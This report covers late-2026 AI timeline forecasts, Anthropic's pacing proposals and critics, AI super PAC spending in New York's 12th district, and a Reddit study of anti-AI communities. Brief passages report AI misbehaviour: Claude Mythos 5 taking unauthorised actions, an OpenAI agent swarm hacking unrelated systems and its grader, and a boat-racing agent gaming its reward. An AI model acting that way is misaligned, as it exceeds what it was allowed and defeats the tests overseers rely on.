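### How the forecasts had changed by late 2026

The AI 2027 team had moved its forecasts later during 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By the spring, the team's forecasts had already started to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

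In November 2026 the change was much larger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR had removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

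In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the joint text's prediction of no strong AGI before 2029. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. But they admitted that their model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, and that they didn't yet know why it had been wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions, included a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

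Narayanan and Kapoor continued to defend their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answering a critic who accepted their picture of the economy but wanted governments to restrict which models companies could release. They had said in their guide that a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't count against them, because their argument was about how slowly people would put those abilities to use. They made one exception, writing that if AI became able to improve itself, it would be "more likely that we're wrong".

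## Anthropic between its critics: a company that warns about AI and builds it

The people who argued over AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" had reputations at stake but not much money, whereas Anthropic has both at stake. Its leaders hold the qualified position that AI could bring extraordinary benefits or a catastrophe, depending on how people build it. The company also earns its money by selling some of the most capable models in the world. Accelerationists accuse it of frightening people to get rules that suit it, and people who want AI development halted accuse it of building the thing it warns about. Two episodes, in October 2025 and the autumn of 2026, brought these accusations into the open.

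### Clark, Sacks and the "mysterious creature"

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

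Clark called himself both an optimist and "deeply afraid". He was optimistic that AI would improve quickly and that people could make it act as they intend, but said success wasn't certain. One reason for his fear was an experiment he and Dario Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI learning to play a boat-racing game scored more by circling, crashing and setting its boat on fire than it would have by finishing the race. Clark thought language models trained to be helpful had the same problem. He also said that AI was starting to contribute to the design of its successors, and that his argument didn't depend on AI being conscious.

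His policy proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In the post, Sacks criticised Anthropic's motives and its effect on regulation but didn't dispute any of Clark's reasons for being afraid. Clark had also questioned motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool.

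The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as saying that managing AI should be "a matter of policy over politics", and that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing". He also listed partnerships with federal agencies, which the company had an obvious interest in keeping. The reply played down a real disagreement, since Amodei had publicly fought an attempt to stop states regulating AI that year.

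Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) noted that Greylock had invested in the company.

Clark's essay also gave people who want AI halted plenty to object to. He described a decade of watching the danger approach from inside OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said the leading labs had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year, with hundreds of billions to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book had come out a month earlier, oppose building superintelligence with today's methods, even if the builder is frightened of it. To them, Clark's fear probably makes his conduct harder to defend, because he can't claim he didn't know about the danger.

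### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

A year later Amodei went much further than Clark had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he argued that companies must make AI more capable at a slower pace. Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days before Amodei's piece appeared.

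Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, then tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

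- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei called Anthropic's approach a "middle way" and noted that its warnings had drawn accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", which is close to the complaint moderates make. But he had also criticised one of the camps. That January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that some of the "least sensible voices" had dominated the worries of 2023 and 2024, and described their thinking as quasi-religious. In September he still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach anyone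 much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Hostile responses came from several directions. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei probably "the most annoying CEO in the country" and told him to "shut up and dribble". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wanted regulation but didn't want Amodei to design it. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. On this view, Amodei's sincerity doesn't matter much, because no company in that position should decide how fast everyone can develop AI.

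On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit supply, because customers then pay more or get less. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing to anything, so the subscribers' claim may be hard to prove. The subscribers also objected as customers, and companies that jointly called for a complete halt could have faced the same lawsuit.

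### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted laws requiring tests, embedded evaluators and speed limits. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day version.

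The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, responded the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thought slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI).

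| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | AI research fully automated about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

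These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. But the basic reasoning doesn't depend on that model's details. While a new AI model is delayed, researchers can keep using their existing ones, which are only slightly worse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He compared the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland considered how much later dangerous AI would arrive anywhere. A delay could therefore hurt Anthropic a lot while making the world only slightly safer. Anthropic was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, as a reader pointed out in the top-rated reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

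Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his views and supported his proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. But Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiated with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland thought development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

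### The quarrel over "free will"

The week before Amodei announced the delay, a separate dispute began over how many decisions people should leave to AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman wanted people to keep "agency over the future", though neither named Anthropic.

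The Axios report contained the main qualification. Amodei had said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. However, the headline was about "surrendering human free will", whereas the report began with giving up "some decision-making power". The report also presented several kinds of statement as examples of where Amodei thought people should step back:

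- In an interview about safety-critical cases, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which is a recommendation.
- He said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, which is a conditional argument.
- He expected AI systems to lead research projects and give orders to people, which is a forecast.
- He described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, but as one possible future.

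Amodei's answer was also selective. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. This rejected the strongest version of the claim, but The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he didn't address his earlier remarks. He did distinguish between letting AI govern people, which he opposed, and letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he said more automation was often desirable.

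Amodei then accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. In his view, they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. All of these executives had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and on the day of Amodei's reply its shares fell below their price on the first day of trading.

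### Would the rules help Anthropic?

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture combines several claims. Safety rules often cost large and small companies similar amounts. A $5 million assessment would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Large companies can therefore gain from rules that are expensive to follow, and Anthropic is a large company that asks for such rules. Sacks also claims that its motive is to weaken competitors and that it exaggerates the danger to get its way.

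Whether Anthropic would gain depends on the rule:

| What Anthropic or Amodei has supported | Who would bear most of the cost | Would Anthropic gain? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on publishing safety protocols | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Not much, because rivals of that size can afford it |
| Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models | Developers of open models, who may earn little from a release | Probably |
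| Action against distillation (training a new model on a stronger one's output) and tighter chip controls | Firms that copy leading models, and Chinese labs | Yes |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for research | Whichever company is ahead | Only if the wait also stops others catching up |
| Keeping state laws and liability for harm | All developers, including Anthropic | Probably not |

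The best evidence for the accusation is Amodei's position on open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Capital Brief reported that he denied wanting to ban them, but wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models and a crackdown on distillation. Both policies could protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. They could also make people safer, since a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

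There is much less evidence of intent, and Sacks offered none in his post. A suspicious reader could cite Clark's remark that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", but Clark was arguing for transparency rules to be adopted before a crisis. The same reader could cite Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing wouldn't mean "sacrificing commercial advantage", but Amodei was trying to persuade companies that would never agree to a plan that ruined them. Anthropic's political donations, which became an issue in New York's 12th congressional district, suggest that it wants regulation but don't show why.

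Several facts count against the accusation. In his 2025 reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, and had proposed an early version of it. The exemption was partial, since smaller developers of the largest models still had lighter duties. Amodei also wrote that harming start-ups made no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That is a good reason not to harm start-ups in general, but it doesn't cover the few that might build a competing model. Lawfare also noted that Amodei repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller companies. And in 2024 Anthropic had asked California to soften SB 1047, which would be odd if it wanted regulation to burden its rivals.

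Amodei's position on federal law is harder to interpret. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should remain free to go further than Congress, and that complying with regulations shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. His support for state laws seems to count against regulatory capture, since large companies often want a single national rule, but 50 sets of rules would also be hardest on small companies. His opposition to protection from lawsuits is better evidence against capture, because Anthropic has more to lose from a big judgment than a start-up with few assets.

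Some of Anthropic's proposals would help it against some competitors, but nobody has proven that this is their purpose. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

### Hypocrisy and the case for a place at the frontier

The charge of hypocrisy is simpler. Anthropic says that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a race to build it makes this more likely, yet it takes part in the race. Critics argue that anyone who believed the warning would stop.

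Anthropic's own statements support part of this. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and warns against AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. But The Straits Times reported that by September Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next model. Anthropic hasn't reached the point Amodei warns against, but it is moving in that direction.

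Accelerationists and people who want a halt also mean different things when they call Anthropic hypocritical. Sacks thought Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, which implies that the company doesn't believe them. Someone who wants a halt can think that the company does believe its warnings and builds AI anyway. These two views of what Anthropic's leaders believe can't both be right.

Amodei argues in Anthropic's defence that other companies would build powerful AI even if Anthropic stopped. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how they build it, so a careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods and show that they are compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested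 in those practices. He also notes that the White House has since advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

If this is right, building AI while warning about it isn't hypocritical, because Anthropic has never said that nobody should build it. But the defence holds only if Anthropic's good influence outweighs the extra speed it causes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its example lowers that by two percentage points by making rivals more careful, and its competition raises it by three by making them hurry, the company has raised the risk to 11%. Nobody has measured either effect. The evidence about recruits comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the answer, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

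Amodei also concedes that a company can set a good example without leading the race, though its influence would be weaker. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, and calls the safety standard Anthropic encourages others to match "woefully inadequate". Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to rely on, because the company itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

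### Distrust of the position or of the motive

Anthropic's money makes it a difficult test of whether moderates attract hostility for being moderate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company's flotation raised a record $81 billion. A critic could agree with every sentence Amodei writes and still distrust him because of his financial stake. Such a stake makes the marketing charge more plausible, but Gary Marcus also made that charge against AI 2027, whose lead author wasn't selling AI.

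OpenAI is a useful comparison because it also warns about AI, builds it and has a great deal of money at stake. It paused some training before Anthropic did, and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, covered OpenAI's support for similar guardrails in November. If building AI while warning about it were enough to provoke accelerationists, OpenAI should provoke them about as much as Anthropic does.

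OpenAI has also been criticised, from the mockery of GPT-2 to the lawsuit over the slowdown. But in October 2025 Sacks singled out Anthropic and blamed it for state regulation, the subject on which the two companies' policies differed most. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it preferred federal rules, while Anthropic gave the bill hesitant approval and later supported SB 53. This difference in policy therefore explains Sacks's choice of target better than moderation or money does. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI also had a better relationship with people close to the administration. By 2026 it employed Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan.

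The people who want a halt didn't become more hostile as Amodei moved towards them. Lifland called Amodei's second essay "a step in the right direction", and Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability. Mowshowitz did object to the optimistic half of Amodei's mixed message, writing that the "most frustrating thing" about the essays was that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential. This was the closest any of these critics came to attacking Amodei for qualifying his position, but Mowshowitz's complaint was that Amodei offered hardly any argument for his claim that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

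## New York's 12th district in 2026: what industry money did to the argument

Most of the attacks on Anthropic came in essays and posts, but in the first half of 2026 Manhattan voters saw a version of the same dispute in television advertisements, mailers and texts. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, spent about $27 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores was a state assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. On 23 June he narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target.

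### The RAISE Act and its two sponsors

Bores, a former employee of the data company Palantir, had co-written New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have in California. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, legislators agreed to drop the ban, bring the text close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

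The softer law didn't protect Bores. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation, had already made him its first target. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). It spent the other $7 million later, at least two months after the concessions. The network may have cared more about what Bores would do in Congress, where he wanted further rules for AI development, chatbots and data centres.

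Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, yet WYSU reported that he didn't attract the same attacks as Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future wanted politicians to learn that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. That would explain the difference, since Bores had led the push for the act and Lasher had followed. Lasher was also the favourite, so attacking him would have been a poor investment. Either way, because both men supported the same law, it is unlikely that Bores was attacked for holding a moderate position.

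### Who gave and who spent

Leading the Future started in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat a sceptical senator the year before. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal filings, shows that the group's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Almost all of it came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, as a donor to the network. OpenAI itself isn't on the tracker's list of top donors.

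The opposing network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit founded by two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. It can give money to super PACs without naming its own donors.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February, and many reports said that the company was paying to defend Bores. That is only partly right, because Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, after the primary, and said that neither gift could be used to support or oppose a candidate for any office.

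The restricted gift could still have helped indirectly. Such a non-profit must usually keep political activity below half of its spending, so if it spends $20 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend almost $20 million of other people's money on candidates. According to Transformer, six Anthropic staff, including Dario Amodei with $1 million, also gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the Public First super PAC, out of the $4.9 million it had raised by the end of September. The super PAC passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm.

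Four committees account for most of the spending on Bores:

| Committee | Connected to | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | $15.0 million | – |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor | $3.3 million | – |
| Dream NYC | Supporters of Bores | At least $0.6 million | – |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | – | $8.1 million |

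The first figure comes from Transformer, which used filings up to 1 December. Larsen's figure comes from WYSU, and Think Big's from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The amount for Dream NYC is a minimum because Transformer recorded it in early June, before the final weeks of the campaign.

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $39 million, mostly because they include different committees. Jobs and Democracy and Think Big together spent about $23 million, WYSU's total for groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. All four committees spent about $27 million, which matches Rogelberg's figure. WYSU's larger total of $29 million covers AI and technology groups more broadly. Adding the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher gives the $39 million that Gothamist reported for all outside groups. *AI Tried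 to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, gives the lowest total. It covers only the two main networks, but even for those it is almost $2 million below what the later filings suggest.

By the four-committee count, Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one. Fortune (2026) described him as a "cautionary tale" of an underdog facing heavy spending by the technology industry until another part of Silicon Valley came to his aid. In his concession statement, Bores said a "handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. Filings show Leading the Future spent $8.1 million. Bores didn't mention the larger sum spent on his own side.

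People at OpenAI funded both sides of the race, so it wasn't simply one company against another. By early June, Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000 and OpenAI employees had given it $57,500, while OpenAI's president was helping to fund the attacks on him.

### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores addressed AI policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Our Town's *Race for Congress* reported that others attacked his past work at Palantir, a contractor for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. A founder of Palantir had given money to the network, so it presumably chose that attack for its effect on Manhattan Democrats rather than because its donors disapproved of Palantir.

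Neither line of attack addressed whether AI is dangerous. A voter could have seen both advertisements without learning how likely Bores thought a catastrophe was, or whether Leading the Future thought he was wrong about it. On the other side, Public First Action ran an advertisement in New Jersey asking viewers to tell Congressman Josh Gottheimer to "stand strong for AI safeguards". "Safeguards" could mean protection against anything from chatbots that harm children to engineered viruses.

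These examples don't show what was typical. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had collected more than 175 AI super PAC advertisements by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Someone could count how many of them mention AI, and how many of those mention a specific risk.

### Philanthropists and hidden donors

Wealthy people were funding the AI safety side well before it had super PACs. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given hundreds of millions of dollars to research and policy groups. In 2023 Politico reported that it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a billionaire's money was steering officials towards speculative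 dangers and away from present harms. They also feared that the resulting rules would suit the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested early.

The criticism has some force, because few people who study wrongful arrests or underpaid data workers have had a funder that large. But a grant doesn't show that the recipient's opinion was bought. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply to a funder who shares their fear, and the funder is more likely to choose them. The money probably has more effect on how many people can argue for a view full time than on what they believe.

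A separate complaint was about secrecy, and it came partly from Transformer, a publication that covers AI safety closely. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the Public First network for raising election money through a group that doesn't have to name its donors. The filings support this, showing that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three quarters of it directly from Public First Action. Transformer also criticised Dream NYC for its close ties to Bores's campaign.

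Leading the Future discloses more about the donors to its super PACs, though it also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that can keep its donors secret. It is less open about where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, reports that the network paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for services such as advertising and consulting. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that this hid the real suppliers, but the Federal Election Commission didn't have enough members to rule.

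### How money can sort a debate

The two networks' stated policies are closer than their spending suggests. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also called for a federal framework when it explained its February gift, but opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The networks therefore disagree about how strict a national law should be and what states may do until there is one. Many positions are possible between theirs, but a super PAC has to spend for or against a candidate.

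Money also gives each camp organisations that last longer than any particular argument, and dozens of consultants and advertising buyers would lose a client if the two sides settled their differences. Kovacevich thinks investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic was promoting state laws. Others then created Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Each network can now raise money by pointing to the other. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the $80 million arrived in the ten days to 30 June, which the organisers credited to anger at the industry's spending.

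Politicians come under pressure to pick a side. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to score lawmakers on AI. Suppose a senator wants one national law, strict testing of the largest models and faster permits for data centres. A scorecard reduces those three views to one number, and whether the senator gets help or faces an opponent with $8 million depends on that number. The senator would be safer adopting one side's whole list or saying nothing about AI. Adopting the whole list would make politicians' positions line up more closely with the two sides, even though the senator hadn't been persuaded of anything.

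The money also makes it easy to accuse an opponent of being bought. Bores's supporters could say this of Leading the Future, and critics of Public First could answer that its policies would benefit Anthropic, a charge that Citation Needed's *Public First* records. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* explained the spending as either a quarrel within the industry over who gets to influence the law or an attempt to make an example of a critic. Readers could accept either explanation without asking whether the RAISE Act was a good law. A determined sceptic could even dismiss the reporting, since Anthropic gives money to NPR and The Intercept is suing OpenAI.

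Lasher's case is a good answer to that kind of dismissal. No AI company spent heavily to elect him, and in his victory speech he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, so a politician can evidently want these rules without being paid to.

It is unknown how much sorting the money has caused. The partisan gaps in polls have several possible explanations, and the advertisements would have reached only some of the people polled. A better test would compare lawmakers' votes and statements on AI before and after the networks began spending, both in districts the networks entered and in similar ones they did not.

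### What the money bought

Leading the Future opposed Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and he lost to Lasher, another sponsor. The result was a success for the group if it aimed only to keep Bores out of Congress, but not if it aimed to keep out supporters of the act. The group may not have caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher was expected to win, had the backing of the retiring congressman and took 39% of the vote with Bloomberg's help.

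Punishing Bores could still have frightened other politicians, as he had warned during the campaign, but there are some signs that it didn't frighten all of them. On the same day, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for the Utah state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he promised to keep working on the subject. In Illinois, La Shawn Ford, who had supported state rules for AI and cryptocurrency, won his congressional primary despite $2.5 million of opposition from cryptocurrency groups, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). But deterrence would be hard to detect, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

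The networks were much more cautious in the autumn. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries across the country, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Leading the Future's total later reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

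The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". That spending alone was about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats, so the final share for contested races was somewhat above The Intercept's figure of 5%, though still small. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

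Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is consistent with a poll of likely voters in three states, in which about three quarters said an AI super PAC's support would make them less likely to back a candidate. However, a rival super PAC that wants tougher rules commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote the way they tell pollsters they will.

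The network may have had a more ordinary reason to spend on safe seats. White describes how cryptocurrency groups give modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friendly lawmakers and improves the groups' record of victories. According to Citation Needed, Leading the Future copied its structure from the cryptocurrency group Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. It may therefore have planned to do the same from the start. Such spending can buy goodwill in Congress even if it doesn't change who sits there. But the network seems unlikely to have been pleased with the results. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

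The November losses also do not show that voters punished AI money specifically. Both networks backed candidates from both parties, and the Republicans they backed could have lost because Republicans in general did badly that night. South Carolina is better evidence because Andrews campaigned on data centres there, but she will have won votes for other reasons too.

### Did the attacks raise the issue's profile?

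Bores thinks the money spent on the race made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at the campaign group Encode AI, went further, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

The attacks probably made Bores better known. He was running in a crowded field, and "first target of the AI industry" is the kind of description that gets a state assemblyman into national newspapers. But candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn who is running, and groups friendly to Bores spent about $19 million on him. Polls taken before mid-February, when the Public First network began supporting him, would separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the support much better than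 the final result does.

The case that the spending raised the profile of AI itself is weaker. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th of 39. The race in Manhattan was one of many possible causes of that rise, including lost jobs, electricity bills and plans for data centres in places where few people had heard of Alex Bores. Given what the advertisements said, voters who noticed AI because of the race may have learned mainly that rich people were fighting over it.

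## Reddit and Bluesky: hostility measured, and views heard in interviews

Ordinary users write the attacks on Reddit and Bluesky, whereas professionals wrote most of those in the New York primary. A study of Reddit counted how often users insult each other over AI, while interviews with Bluesky and Mastodon users gave people most of an hour to explain their views. The study and the interviews give very different impressions of how divided people are.

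### Counting insults on Reddit

Reddit consists of discussion boards called subreddits, which users create and moderate. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared 21 subreddits devoted to the conflict over generative AI with four about AI in general. They began with 74 candidates, taking some from an earlier study and finding others by following links and searching Reddit for phrases such as "AI art theft" and "ban AI".

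The researchers read each candidate subreddit's name, description and 20 randomly chosen posts. They counted a subreddit as devoted to the conflict if its name or description said that it existed to support, oppose or debate AI. If that was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about doing so. They also used the posts to determine which side each subreddit was on, and identified 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI ones and two mixed ones. The general communities were the four largest that qualified, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

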